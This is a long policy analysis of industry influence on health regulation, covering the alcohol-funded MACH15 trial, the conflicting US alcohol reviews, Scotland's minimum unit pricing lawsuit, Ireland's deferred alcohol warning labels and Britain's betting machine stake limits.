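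The emails prove that officials and researchers courted the companies, hid this from colleagues, and reassured donors about results the companies might dislike. They are weaker evidence that the companies changed the design. Carlsberg suggested trial centres in Denmark, Russia and China, and the investigators opened one in Copenhagen but none in Russia or China. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and companies "coproduced" a biased design. They also conclude, reasonably, that the companies paid to advance their commercial interests, but the emails show only what the companies told outsiders. The companies may not have needed to demand much. The officials knew the trial was unlikely to go ahead without industry money, which gave them and the researchers a reason to offer a design the companies would like. A statutory levy would have removed that pressure, because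 the companies would have had to pay whatever the study's design.

Cigarette makers had to set up their own research bodies in the 1950s, but alcohol companies could work through a government institute, and their contact with it went well beyond the MACH15 trial. For *Interactions Between the U.S. National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, Mitchell and McCambridge (2023) read 4,784 pages of emails between three senior officials and the industry. They found 43 staff members who, on matters other than MACH15, had dealings with 15 companies and industry organisations or discussed those dealings internally. In 2014 one official asked a Diageo representative to suggest titles for an international report on alcohol policy, saying that one of its authors was letting the official choose.

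These habits continued for years, so the institute comes closer than NIH as a whole to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. But it is again hard to show that the companies caused them. The institute's leaders believed in the benefits of moderate drinking long before MACH15, and the companies may have sought them out for that reason. NIH itself ended the trial within three months of the second Times report, and in December 2018 it issued stricter rules for accepting outside money.

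### Two reviews for one set of guidelines

The end of MACH15 left the government without a trial to draw on when it revised its drinking advice. A 1990 law requires the health and agriculture departments to publish new dietary guidelines every five years. For the 2025–2030 edition, the government ended up with two reviews of the evidence on alcohol.

The first review was the Alcohol Intake and Health Study. A federal committee that coordinates work against underage drinking approved it in April 2022, and Robert Vincent, an alcohol policy official in the health department, oversaw it. Six outside scientists, three from the United States and three from Canada, carried it out. In December 2022 Congress ordered the second review and gave $1.3 million to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, to conduct it. Congress required an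 unbiased panel with no conflicts of interest.

MACH15 affected the choice of experts for the new guidelines. The New York Times reported in a December 2023 headline that scientists from the "discredited" study would not advise the government on them. Some members of the National Academies panel still had financial ties to the alcohol industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Health risks of alcohol accelerate after one drink a day, study finds* (2026).

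The National Academies panel reported first, in 2024. It found that moderate drinkers, those within the old limits of two drinks a day for men and one for women, had a lower overall death rate than people who had never drunk. It also found that moderate drinking raised the risk of breast cancer. The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* states that none of the panel's conclusions reached its highest grade of certainty.

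In January 2025 the six scientists published their draft, Shield, Keyes and colleagues (2025), *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study*. They estimated that a person who has more than seven drinks a week faces a lifetime risk of at least 1 in 1,000 of dying from alcohol, and that above nine drinks the risk exceeds 1 in 100. These estimates rest on relative risks for separate conditions, each compared with people who have never drunk:

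| Condition | Men, 1 drink a day | Men, 2 drinks | Women, 1 drink | Women, 2 drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cirrhosis | 1.37 | 2.10 | 2.33 | 5.38 |
| Accidental injuries | 1.29 | 1.68 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| Road injuries | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| Stroke from a blocked artery | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Heart disease from blocked arteries | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The heart disease figures could be due to chance, but the lower risk of stroke at one drink a day could not. That benefit disappears at two drinks a day, leaving less to offset the harm, which probably helps explain why the total risk rises so steeply above seven drinks a week.

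### Why the reviews disagreed

The two groups of scientists counted different deaths. The National Academies panel compared total deaths among drinkers and people who have never drunk. If 100 of 1,000 people who had never drunk died before the age of 70, and 90 of 1,000 light drinkers did, this method would show a 10% lower risk among the drinkers. Shield and colleagues added up only the deaths that alcohol is known to cause or prevent. If drinking caused two deaths from cancer and prevented one from stroke among the 1,000 drinkers, they would report one extra death per 1,000.

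Both counts could be right, but the 11 fewer deaths among the drinkers would still need explaining. Light drinkers may earn more, exercise more or see doctors more often, or alcohol may have benefits that scientists have not yet established.

Neither method avoids the problem. The National Academies panel left former drinkers out of its comparisons, which addresses Shaper's objection but not the concern about income and habits. The apparent benefit can remain after former drinkers are excluded. In *Wine consumption, Mediterranean diet, and cardiovascular risk in two Spanish cohorts*, people who averaged between half a drink and three drinks a day still had a death rate 18% lower than abstainers after researchers excluded former drinkers and adjusted for other differences.

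Shield and colleagues had to decide which conditions alcohol causes, and they asked expert panels to choose the best estimate of risk for each one. Most of those estimates came from observational studies with the same weaknesses. The researchers also had to correct for underreporting, since people report drinking only about half of the alcohol that shops sell. Ned Calonge, who led the National Academies panel, told the Inquirer that such models have potential biases too. He stood by his panel's conclusions, but said he didn't think anyone should start drinking for their health.

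Genetic studies compare people who inherit gene variants that lead them to drink less with everyone else. Because inheritance is largely a matter of chance, the comparison works almost like a randomized trial. These studies have found no protection from light drinking, although critics doubt some of the assumptions behind them. Shield and colleagues mentioned them but left them out of their calculations, which they probably would not have done if they had wanted to make alcohol look as dangerous as possible.

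### The campaign against the study

The alcohol industry complained to government officials about the Alcohol Intake and Health Study for several years, calling it ideologically driven and scientifically flawed. After the draft appeared, the industry launched campaigns to discredit it, according to Ungar and Swenson (2026, *A Biden-era study told Americans to drink less alcohol*). The companies had an obvious interest, because a limit of one drink a day would have halved the amount that official advice allowed men.

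Members of Congress took up similar complaints. The House Oversight Committee began an investigation in April 2024 and subpoenaed the health department that September. In January 2026, while officials were finishing the guidelines, the committee's Republican majority published a report that called the study "fraught with bias" and urged the government to ignore it.

Some of the committee's evidence is strong. The contractor who largely chose the six scientists sat on the board of an advocacy group, the U.S. Alcohol Policy Alliance, a conflict of interest even though no company paid for it. Two of the six had led the work on Canada's strict 2023 drinking guidance. Minutes from March 2023, before the scientists had produced any results, record a plan to follow "the Canadian approach". According to minutes from April 2024, officials discussed marking documents as "pre-decisional and deliberative"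 so that the public could not obtain them under freedom of information law. The health department under President Biden gave the committee only 31 pages that answered its requests.

Other parts of the report are weaker. The committee treated earlier research linking alcohol to harm as proof of bias, although most specialists have published such findings. It accused one scientist of involvement in the Canadian guidance because the Canadians had cited his work more than 20 times. It wrote that the study was intended to conclude that no amount of alcohol is safe. The draft described risks that begin at low levels of drinking, but it also reported the lower risk of stroke.

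In its legal argument, the committee described the study as a duplicate of work that Congress had already given to the National Academies, but officials had approved the study eight months before Congress ordered that review. In March 2024 Congress told the two departments to "consider" the National Academies' findings. It did not tell them to "only consider" those findings until it passed a new spending law in November 2025, ten months after the draft appeared. The committee treated the later wording as confirmation of what Congress had always meant.

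The committee's objection to the group that commissioned the study was stronger, because a committee on underage drinking is an odd choice to work on advice for adults. Vincent answers that adult and teenage drinking are connected. The draft cites research in which a 5% rise in binge drinking among a state's adults was associated with a 12% rise in the likelihood that its teenagers drank.

### How the drink limits disappeared

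Rumney (2026) reported for Reuters that in early 2025 health officials were drafting advice that nobody should have more than one drink a day. The guidelines that the Trump administration published in January 2026 advised Americans to drink less alcohol for better health, but did not give a number of drinks. Alcohol Justice, a group that campaigns against the industry, points out that the government also dropped a page of explanation that included cancer warnings.

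For example, a man who has two drinks every day was within the limit under the old guidelines but would have been at twice the limit under the draft. The new guidelines advise that drinking less would be better, but they don't specify whether his habit carries a small risk or a large one.

Vincent blames the industry and the administration. In an interview with Scientific American, *Former U.S. health official explains*, he recalls industry contacts telling him to "kill this thing" and colleagues in the health department saying the same. The scientists submitted their final report in March 2025, and he says the new administration essentially ignored it. He lost his job the next month in a wave of federal layoffs and believes officials targeted him for defending the study.

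The health department denies that it sidelined the study. Its spokeswoman, Emily Hilliard, said officials had reviewed it alongside the other evidence and followed the usual process. But taken literally, the law of November 2025 barred the departments from giving the study any weight, so either they went beyond their instructions or the review made no difference to the advice.

Vincent is a good witness to what people said to him. When Ungar and Swenson published their article, the department had not responded to his claim that he was told to kill the study. His explanation for his dismissal is less certain, because the same cuts removed many officials whose work had nothing to do with alcohol. He also says the pressure came partly from the prevention side of his own department, whose staff may have had reasons unrelated to the industry, such as avoiding a fight with Congress.

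The industry opposed the study, Congress restricted the evidence the departments could use, and a planned limit disappeared. These events are well documented, but the connection between them remains an inference. The committee does not identify who proposed the word "only", and the administration was often hostile to its predecessor's work. The outcome also differed from what either review might have suggested. If the departments had followed the National Academies, they could have kept the old limits. Advice to drink less is worse for the industry than those limits in one respect, because it implies that every drink harms health. Mehmet Oz, a senior health official, defended the new wording partly by saying that drinking brings people together.

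Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, showing that policy moved away from the public interest, is also harder to meet here than it was for tobacco. A critic has to say what the right limit was, and the two reviews reached different conclusions. Measured against the draft limit, the final guideline was weaker. Oppenheimer and Bayer had argued after MACH15 that officials should tell the public plainly when the evidence is uncertain. The government could have published both estimates and explained the dispute, which would have told drinkers more than a guideline with no number.

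On 9 June 2026 the scientists published their study in the *Journal of Studies on Alcohol and Drugs*, alongside an editorial with Vincent's criticisms. They now estimate that 1 in 25 men who have 14 drinks a week, the old limit, will die from alcohol, according to HealthDay's *Study offers new benchmark for health risks tied to alcohol consumption*. They recommended that adults who drink have no more than one drink a day. The government is due to revise its advice again around 2030, when the last volunteers in the Spanish trial should also complete their four years.

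## Alcohol price and label laws in Scotland and Ireland

Scotland and Ireland passed laws that bind sellers, whereas the American guidelines only advised people how much to drink. In 2012 the Scottish Parliament voted for a minimum price for alcohol, and in 2018 the Irish parliament voted to require health warnings on bottles and cans. Alcohol companies kept fighting both laws after they passed. A lawsuit delayed the Scottish law by about five years, and the Irish government has postponed the labels until September 2028.

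### How a minimum price works

A British unit is 10 millilitres (8 grams) of pure alcohol, a little over half an American standard drink. Under the Scottish Act, shops and pubs may not sell alcohol below a set price per unit, which ministers proposed to fix at 50p. A 70-centilitre bottle of vodka at 40% strength contains 28 units, so it must cost at least £14. The minimum does not affect a bottle that already sells for £20.

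The heaviest drinkers tend to buy the cheapest alcohol, so a price floor affects them most. *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) notes that the death rate from causes specific to alcohol is more than five times higher in Scotland's most deprived areas than in its least deprived. Parliament required ministers to report on the law's effects after five years, and set the law to lapse after six unless parliament voted to keep it.

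### Five years in court

The Scotch Whisky Association, a trade body, challenged the Act together with two Belgian organisations representing spirits and wine exporters, according to Monckton Chambers' *Supreme Court victory clears way for Scotland to introduce minimum pricing* (2017). Scottish ministers promised not to start the minimum price until the case was over. Their caution is understandable, because if they had started and then lost, shops would have had to change their prices twice and companies might have claimed damages. But the promise let the challengers delay the law by continuing to appeal. Australia, by contrast, introduced plain cigarette packs while foreign claims against them were still pending.

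The companies relied on European Union law, which then applied in Scotland. EU countries may not restrict imports from one another. A price floor restricts imports because it stops foreign producers with lower costs from undercutting local rivals, and Scottish ministers accepted this. A country can still justify a restriction if it is a suitable way to protect health and nothing less damaging to trade would work as well. The companies accepted that reducing harm from alcohol was a legitimate aim, but argued that higher taxes would achieve it with less damage to trade.

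The argument for a tax instead of a minimum price was serious. A tax leaves producers free to compete on price, and the extra money goes to the government, whereas a minimum price leaves it with shops and producers.

A Scottish judge rejected the challenge in 2013. The appeal judges then asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply the law. It answered in 2015 that national courts must examine objectively whether the government's evidence supports its choice of measure. The Scottish appeal court ruled for the government in 2016, and the companies appealed again. In November 2017 seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously dismissed the appeal.

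According to the UK Supreme Court's own summary of *Scotch Whisky Association and others (Appellants) v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017), the judges agreed with the companies that EU law would allow taxes to vary by narrow bands of alcoholic strength, a point the Scottish courts had rejected. They still thought a tax would work less well than a minimum price. Raising the price of a £10 bottle of vodka to £14 would take £4 of tax, which would also raise the price of a £25 bottle that few of the drinkers at greatest risk buy. A supermarket could also absorb the tax and sell the cheap vodka at a loss to attract customers.

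The companies also complained that ministers had not properly studied the effect on the European market. The judges replied that health and trade cannot be measured on the same scale, and that courts should not second-guess the value a legislature puts on health. They expected the effect on the market to be minor. The law's time limit, which looks like a concession to opponents, also helped the government's case because it showed that the policy was provisional. *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol* (Beeston, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) also credits the time limit with helping the law to survive.

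The minimum price started on 1 May 2018, less than six months after the judgment. *Minimum Alcohol Pricing is Appropriate & Necessary* (MacCulloch, 2017) puts the delay caused by the lawsuit at five years. The lawsuit also weakened the policy slightly, because the price was still 50p when it took effect. If prices rise by 2% a year, 50p after five years buys what 45p bought at the start.

### Deaths after May 2018

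Wyper and colleagues used a controlled interrupted time series. They modelled the trend and seasonal pattern in Scotland's monthly rate of deaths wholly caused by alcohol, such as deaths from alcoholic liver disease, from January 2012 to April 2018. They included England's death rate to account for anything that affected both countries. They then estimated how far the Scottish rate moved away from the expected path in the 32 months after the minimum price began.

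| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths wholly caused by alcohol | −13.4% | −18.4 to −8.3 |
| Deaths from chronic causes, such as liver disease | −14.9% | −20.8 to −8.5 |
| Deaths from acute causes, such as alcohol poisoning | +6.6% | −13.7 to +31.8 |
| Hospital stays wholly caused by alcohol | −4.1% | −8.3 to +0.3 |

Deaths fell by the equivalent of 156 a year (confidence interval 69 to 243). The drop was clearest in the poorest 40% of areas, as the policy's designers had hoped.

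Alcohol deaths did not visibly fall. From late 2019 they rose in both Scotland and England, to the highest rates of the study period. The 13% reduction is relative to an estimate of deaths in Scotland without minimum pricing, which would have risen more. That estimate depends on England being a good guide to what would have happened in Scotland. England's death rate was about half of Scotland's, and anything else that changed only in Scotland around 2018 could distort the result.

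Wyper and colleagues tested the estimate in several ways. The fall stayed between 13% and 14% when they replaced England as the comparison with its northern regions or with deaths from kidney and urinary conditions, and it was 13.1% when they left out the pandemic. When they reran the analysis as if the policy had begun six months early, the estimated fall shrank to 2.1%, which chance could explain, as they would expect if the price caused the fall. The tests don't rule out another Scottish change at about the same time, but such a change would have had to reduce deaths from chronic drinking in particular.

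Wyper and colleagues give two reasons why a policy that cut alcohol sales by only 3% could have cut deaths by 13%. The households that had bought the most alcohol cut back most, and the risk of harm rises steeply among the heaviest drinkers. A small average fall in drinking can therefore include a large fall among the people most likely to die.

The hospital results are much less certain. The overall fall could be due to chance, and it became a small rise when the researchers compared Scotland with north-west England. Acute harm may have increased, since nearly all groups showed that pattern. Some dependent drinkers may have spent less on food to afford alcohol, or switched from cider to spirits, and so become drunk faster.

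The Scottish Government, which had spent years defending the policy, paid for the study, and most of the researchers worked for the national public health agency. This is a conflict of interest by the standard that researchers apply to industry-funded work. But the researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a method afterwards that favoured the policy, and they say the funder had no role in the work.

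The Scottish Parliament renewed its minimum unit pricing law in 2024, and ministers raised the minimum price to 65p per unit of alcohol that September. Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026) warn in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* that the price has to rise with inflation to remain effective.

### A rough cost of the delay

Multiplying the yearly deaths averted by the years of litigation gives an estimate of what the lawsuit cost in lives. The sum needs three assumptions:

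1. Without the lawsuit, ministers would have started the minimum price in about spring 2013, five years earlier than they did. They might have needed longer to prepare, so the table also uses four years.
2. The policy would have prevented as many deaths a year then as it did from 2018 to 2020.
3. Nothing else would have held it up.

| Deaths averted per year | Four-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
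| 69 (lower end of the interval) | 276 | 345 |
| 156 (central estimate) | 624 | 780 |
| 243 (upper end) | 972 | 1,215 |

The central estimate is about 780 deaths, with a fair range of roughly 300 to 1,200. The range covers chance variation and the length of the delay, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out deaths that alcohol causes only in part, such as those from many cancers, and ignores the higher real value of 50p in 2013. However, some of the people the policy saved were already seriously ill and may have lived only a few years longer.

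Responsibility for these deaths is hard to divide. The companies had a right to sue, and the judges needed several years to settle a question that was open when the case began. Ministers chose to wait, but in 2012 nobody had the figures from Wyper and colleagues, only forecasts. The companies kept the money from the sales they made during the delay.

### Ireland's warning labels

Ireland's Public Health (Alcohol) Act took three years to get through the Oireachtas and became law in October 2018. It restricted advertising, sponsorship and the display of alcohol in shops, and included a minimum price, which began in 2022. Section 12 required health labels, and the government published draft rules for them in June 2022. The European Commission, which can object to national product rules, had raised no objection when its scrutiny ended in January 2023, according to *Alcohol labelling* (2025) by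 Alcohol Action Ireland, which campaigns for the labels.

The health minister, Stephen Donnelly, signed the regulations in May 2023. HSE's *Frequently Asked Questions on Alcohol Health Labelling*, guidance from Ireland's public health service, sets out what each container must carry:

- a warning that drinking alcohol causes liver disease;
- a warning of a direct link between alcohol and fatal cancers;
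- a symbol warning against drinking in pregnancy;
- the grams of alcohol and the calories in the container;
- the address of a public health website.

A 75-centilitre bottle of wine at 13% strength would have to state that it contains about 77 grams of alcohol, which is five and a half American standard drinks. Producers may put the information on a sticker but not behind a QR code.

Donnelly said in the Department of Health's *Ministers for Health bring into law the world’s first comprehensive health labelling* that he looked forward to other countries following Ireland's example. The government gave businesses three years to prepare, so the labels were due on 22 May 2026.

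### Who lobbied whom in 2025

Journalists and campaigners used Ireland's freedom of information law to obtain letters and meeting notes from the months before the deferral. Drinks Ireland, which represents alcohol producers, and Retail Ireland, which represents shops, belong to Ibec, the country's main business lobby. The Taoiseach is Ireland's prime minister.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
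|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Drinks Ireland | Asked the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, for a meeting about labels |
| 6 March | Drinks Ireland | Asked the health minister, Jennifer Carroll MacNeill, to change the labels' layout and size |
| 11 April | Drinks Ireland and several producers | Met the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, and sought a delay |
| 15 May | Burke | Asked Carroll MacNeill to pause the labels |
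| 29 May | Alcohol Action Ireland and the Royal College of Physicians in Ireland | Met Carroll MacNeill about the labels |
| 3 June | Ibec's chief executive | Asked the Taoiseach for a deferral |
| 20 June | Retail Ireland | Asked Burke for a four-year deferral |
| 16 July | Carroll MacNeill | Told the Oireachtas, for the 23rd time since April, that the labels would start in May 2026 |
| 22 July | Cabinet | Deferred the labels to 2028 |

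Drinks Ireland asked for weaker label rules in March and for a delay in April. Between the two requests, the US trade representative's office published its annual list of foreign trade barriers, which included the Irish labels. The Trump administration was threatening heavy tariffs on European goods at the time, and Irish producers depend on American customers.

According to a note of the April meeting, described in The Irish Times' *Drinks Ireland warned Taoiseach* (2025), Drinks Ireland told Martin that the United States had identified the labels as a barrier to trade. This was true, but the complaint in the US report came from alcohol companies, which had "raised concerns" that the labels would be costly and might disrupt exports.

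The American position also depended on politics. The trade office had raised the same objection on the industry's behalf under President Biden but dropped it after a public outcry, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Advocates Question Renewed Opposition to Ireland Alcohol Labeling Law*.

Health groups lobbied too. The official register at Lobbying.ie shows that in April Alcohol Action Ireland met a junior minister, spoke to the chief medical officer and sent more than 100 emails to politicians. Organisations in 11 other countries also wrote to the government. But the health groups mostly reached health officials, who already agreed with them, while the industry concentrated on the departments responsible for business and trade. In *New alcohol labels should have been introduced today, but lobbyists derailed them*, Gilheany, the chief executive of Alcohol Action Ireland, counts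 at least seven face-to-face meetings about labels between the industry and ministers in four months. She is a party to the dispute, but the dated letters support her account of which ministers the industry approached. Tobacco companies have also lobbied business and trade departments in countries where health ministries refuse to meet them.

### The case for waiting

Burke made the government's fullest argument in his letter to Carroll MacNeill. The Irish Times' *Warning labels on alcohol an idea from ‘different time’* (2025) quotes him as accepting the "overarching health benefits" of the labels. But he warned that they would raise costs for producers and prices for consumers when trade was already uncertain, and that a small open economy could suffer badly. He added that other EU governments had objected and that the drinks industry had lobbied intensely. Ministers heard on 22 July that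 a two-year deferral would also give companies more time to prepare.

Labels and tariffs are less connected than this argument suggests. The labels apply only to drinks sold in Ireland, so Irish whiskey exported to the United States would not need them. A tariff would hurt producers' exports, while the labels would add to their costs at home. It is reasonable to spare producers the cost of labelling while they deal with a tariff, but that justifies a delay only until the trade dispute is settled.

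The deferral could also have been a gesture to the United States. In April, Burke had said in a radio interview that the government might remove the warnings to help trade. The gesture, if it was one, did not end the complaint. Vinetur's *US trade report targets EU wine labels* reports that the US trade office raised the Irish labels again in 2026.

Drinks Industry Ireland's *Drinks Ireland welcomes deferral of new labelling requirements* reports the industry's claim that the labels would have raised packaging and labelling costs by about 35%. These costs are a small part of a drink's price. If packaging and labelling cost 80 cent on a €14 bottle, a 35% rise adds 28 cent, or 2% of the price. A small distillery that prints short runs would pay more per bottle, although it could use stickers. Some Irish and imported drinks already carried the labels a year before the original deadline.

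The industry's other argument was about the European single market. The European wine companies' association had argued that the labels broke single-market rules and were disproportionate, and it called the delay "undeniably good news" in Decanter's *Ireland delays ‘landmark’ health warnings on alcohol*. Drinks Ireland wants any new label to come from the EU. Separate national labels would be a real problem, because if all 27 member states designed their own, a small winery could need 27 versions of the same bottle.

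The EU has no common health warning for alcohol. EU Law Analysis (2024) notes that several countries already require their own labels about pregnancy or the legal drinking age. EU law also exempts most alcoholic drinks from listing ingredients and calories. Wine producers have had to provide both since December 2023, but they may put most of the information behind a QR code. If Ireland waited for an EU warning, it would therefore be replacing a law that has a start date with a proposal that nobody has yet made. Cigarette companies similarly offered voluntary codes in place of binding rules.

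No court has ruled on the single-market objection to the Irish labels. A court would ask, as in the Scottish case, whether the measure is a suitable way to protect health and whether something less restrictive would work as well. Ireland would have a reasonable chance of winning because labels leave producers free to set their own prices, but it could lose because the rule makes foreign producers print special packs for a small country.

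### How much the lobbying mattered

Industry influence is easier to document in the Irish case than in the American menthol case. Burke asked for what the industry had asked for and mentioned its lobbying in his letter. Cabinet was told that the deferral followed concerns from "domestic interests" at a government trade forum. Drinks Ireland does not deny its part, and describes its concerns as "legitimate, transparent, and made through the normal channels" in The Irish Times' *International organisations raised concern over alcohol health warning label delay* (2025).

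Still, companies had opposed the labels for more than a decade without stopping them, and the threat of tariffs was new in 2025. The delay most likely needed both the lobbying and the tariff threat. Ministers would have had no good reason to reopen a settled law without the threat, and they might not have connected tariffs with labels if companies had not lobbied them.

One deferral is not enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. By July 2025 the government had brought 28 of the Act's 31 provisions into force, including the advertising limits and the minimum price, both of which probably threaten sales more than a label does.

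If the government had given companies 18 months to prepare instead of three years, the labels would have been on bottles by November 2024, before Trump returned to office, and his tariff threats would have come too late to postpone them. Gilheany similarly writes that delays leave room for "unforeseen opportunities".

### What the labels might have done

Ireland has no equivalent of the Scottish death estimates because its label rule has not started, but the early labels offer a hint of the effect. McCarthaigh (2026) reports in *Irish consumers influenced to buy less or no alcohol* that 25% of shoppers who noticed the warnings said they had bought less alcohol or none on that trip as a result. According to Alcohol Action Ireland, only about a third of the people surveyed had noticed a label, so the shoppers who said this were about 8% of the whole group. The survey did not measure sales,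 and people are not very good at reporting why they bought something. More shoppers would notice the warnings if every bottle had one, but the effect might fade as people got used to them.

Alcohol Action Ireland's *Lancet Commission report underlines importance of no further delays to labelling* (2026) estimates that doctors will diagnose more than 2,000 cancers caused by alcohol during the delay. The estimate covers all such cancers, including those that labels would not have prevented. If labels prevented one in a hundred, the delay would account for about 20 cancers, many of which would take years to appear. A figure comparable to the Scottish one would require an estimate of the labels' effect on drinking, which nobody can make well until labels are compulsory.

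### Delay by judges and delay by ministers

Scotland's delay lasted about five years and Ireland's is due to last 27 months, so the Scottish lawsuit has so far held up the law for longer. But Scotland's delay had a defined end, because ministers had tied the start of the minimum price to the end of the case, and the companies eventually had no higher court to appeal to. Both sides had to put their evidence to judges, who published their reasons. Those rulings also removed the main legal objection to minimum pricing, which helped other governments. *An evaluation of the impact of a national Minimum Unit Price* records that Wales introduced a minimum price in 2020 and Ireland in 2022.

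In September 2025 Carroll MacNeill deferred Ireland's alcohol labelling rules by signing the *Public Health (Alcohol) (Labelling) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (Irish Statute Book, 2025), which replace the start date of 22 May 2026 with "3 years after the date on which they are made". She needed no new act of parliament, and a later minister could change the date again in the same way. In Lithuania, opponents of the petrol station ban had to win a vote in parliament to stop it, and they lost by two votes. If the Oireachtas had written the start date into the 2018 Act, Irish ministers would have needed a similar vote to change it.

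Ministers can defend this flexibility. A government has to respond to events such as a trade war faster than a court can, and voters can remove ministers but not judges. The deferral also leaves the rule intact, whereas a court might have struck the labels down for good. But lobbying for a deferral is much less risky for a company than suing. A lost case can set a precedent that helps the next government, as the Scottish one did, while a company that fails to get a deferral can ask again the following month.

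The new date is already in question. In November 2025 Italy's agriculture minister said his Irish counterpart, Martin Heydon, had told him that Ireland would drop its national labels and leave the matter to the EU, according to Alcohol Action Ireland's *Heydon must clarify position as EU reports raise serious questions* (2025). In December Heydon told the Oireachtas that he knew of no change beyond the two-year delay. According to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 587 & 667* (2025), Carroll MacNeill replied that by law the labels would start on 3 September 2028. She had given similar assurances about May 2026 until six days before the Cabinet changed the date.

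In November 2026 Drinks Ireland was using a new report by the consultancy Indecon to argue that labels should be handled at EU level, according to Vinetur's *Alcohol Action Ireland says industry report seeks to derail Irish warning labels* (2026). The Indecon report emphasised that the sector pays €1.2 billion a year in excise duty and €1.4 billion in value-added tax.

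## Betting machines and gambling research in Britain

Irish ministers could postpone the alcohol labels because they controlled the start date. In 2018 British ministers tried to postpone a lower limit on betting machines, but members of Parliament, many from the governing party, made them reverse the decision in just over two weeks. By then bookmakers had operated the machines under a much higher limit for about 15 years, while governments held reviews and asked for more evidence of harm. Gambling companies provided much of the money for that research and chose how much to give until a compulsory levy began in April 2025.

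### How the machines work

Fixed-odds betting terminals are electronic machines in betting shops that let customers play roulette and similar games. Until 2019, customers could bet up to £100 every 20 seconds (BusinessLIVE, *William Hill to shut 700 betting shops after gambling curbs*, 2019).

British roulette has 37 numbers but pays winners as if there were 36, so the shop keeps on average 1/37 of all stakes, or 2.7%. This margin is small, but the speed of the machines made it expensive. A player who bet £100 on each of 180 spins an hour would stake £18,000 and lose £486 on average. A player who bet only on red would have about a one in three chance of losing more than £1,000 within the hour. At £2 a spin, the average loss is about £10 an hour, and a player would have to lose every spin for nearly three hours to lose £1,000.

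Snowdon (2016), in *Fixed-odds betting terminals*, a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, argued that the media had greatly exaggerated spending on the machines by confusing stakes with losses. Someone who arrives with £20 and keeps betting the winnings can stake several hundred pounds and still lose only £20. Snowdon put the machines' share of Britain's gambling expenditure at 13.6% and found no evidence that problem gambling had become more common since 1999.

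### From a disputed machine to the 2005 Act

A tax change made the machines profitable. Until October 2001 bookmakers paid a 6.75% tax on stakes, so a £100 roulette bet would have cost them £6.75 to win an average of £2.70. The government then began taxing their gross profits instead. Only casinos could legally offer roulette, but bookmakers argued that the machines were legal because they took bets on numbers drawn by a computer elsewhere. The regulator disputed this, and in 2003 the two sides settled on a voluntary code that allowed four machines per shop, a maximum stake of £100 and a maximum prize of £500.

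Parliament put essentially the same limits into the Gambling Act 2005, which gave bookmakers a legal right to offer machines whose legality had been in doubt. The culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, told MPs in 2018 that the number of machines had risen by 37% in the last three years of the Labour government (Parallel Parliament, *Fixed Odds Betting Terminals*, 2018).

In 2013 the next government reviewed the £100 limit and kept it, saying it needed better evidence of how the machines caused harm. From April 2015 players who wanted to stake more than £50 had to identify themselves or pay at the counter. Another review began in October 2016. Ministers had some reason to ask for evidence, because people who already have a gambling problem may seek out fast games, so a survey that finds many of them at the machines cannot show what caused the problem. But ministers treated the uncertainty as a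 reason to keep the £100 limit, which came from the 2003 settlement and not from research on what was safe.

### The decision to cut the stake to £2

From October 2017 to January 2018 the government consulted on new stake limits between £50 and £2. Gambling companies had proposed higher stakes and more machines in other categories, but ministers rejected most of these proposals. The culture department (DCMS) received 7,361 survey responses and 243 further submissions, according to its *Consultation on proposals for changes to Gaming Machines and Social Responsibility Measures* (2017). The regulator, the Gambling Commission, advised a limit of £30 or less for roulette.

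Ministers went further than the regulator had advised. Tracey Crouch, the minister for sport, announced the £2 limit on 17 May 2018 (Crouch 2018, *Tracey Crouch's statement on the Government Response to the Consultation*). She told MPs that 11.5% of people who played machines in betting shops were problem gamblers and that another 32% were at risk. She conceded that the overall rate of problem gambling had not changed since the 2005 Act.

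Her best evidence came from records of play. Players had lost more than £1,000 in 170,000 sessions of roulette on the machines. The average stake was above £2 in all of these sessions, and losses that large still occurred at stakes of £5 and £10. A limit of £30 would therefore still have allowed such losses, though the records don't show how many players a lower limit would keep from addiction.

### A start date postponed and restored

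Crouch did not set a start date in May. In the Budget that October, the Treasury announced that the limit would begin in October 2019, though many MPs had expected April. Wright denied that this was a delay, citing a June motion in which 48 MPs had complained that the limit was not due until April 2020. He said that betting shops needed time to plan for job losses, and that the government had to raise the duty on online gaming at the same time to replace the lost tax. He also said that companies' profits played no part in the decision, and that there would have been no £2 limit at all if ministers had done what bookmakers wanted.

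Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, answered that the industry itself had recognised it needed only nine to 12 months. The Labour MP Clive Efford thought the Treasury had won the argument because it collected so much tax from the machines. Tom Watson, Labour's deputy leader, said bookmakers would gain an estimated £900 million from the extra six months. Crouch expected players to lose over £1.6 billion between the announcement and October 2019, which comes to nearly £600 million for six months, so Watson's figure is probably too high if hers is right.

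Crouch resigned on 1 November. In her letter to the prime minister, quoted by The Independent, she blamed "commitments made by others to those with registered interests". She didn't name them. According to Sky Sports, she also wrote that the Treasury had insisted on linking the two measures to protect its revenue, which was "not a technical necessity".

More than 70 MPs, many of them Conservatives, then backed an amendment to the government's budget legislation to force the earlier date, as Jersey Evening Post's *Government in climbdown over maximum betting machine stakes amid Commons revolt* (2018) describes. Reuters' *UK brings forward planned changes to gambling regulations* (2018) reports that ministers faced defeat on the amendment the following week. On 14 November Wright (2018) moved both the stake limit and the online duty to April 2019, which suggests that Crouch had been right about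 the technical point.

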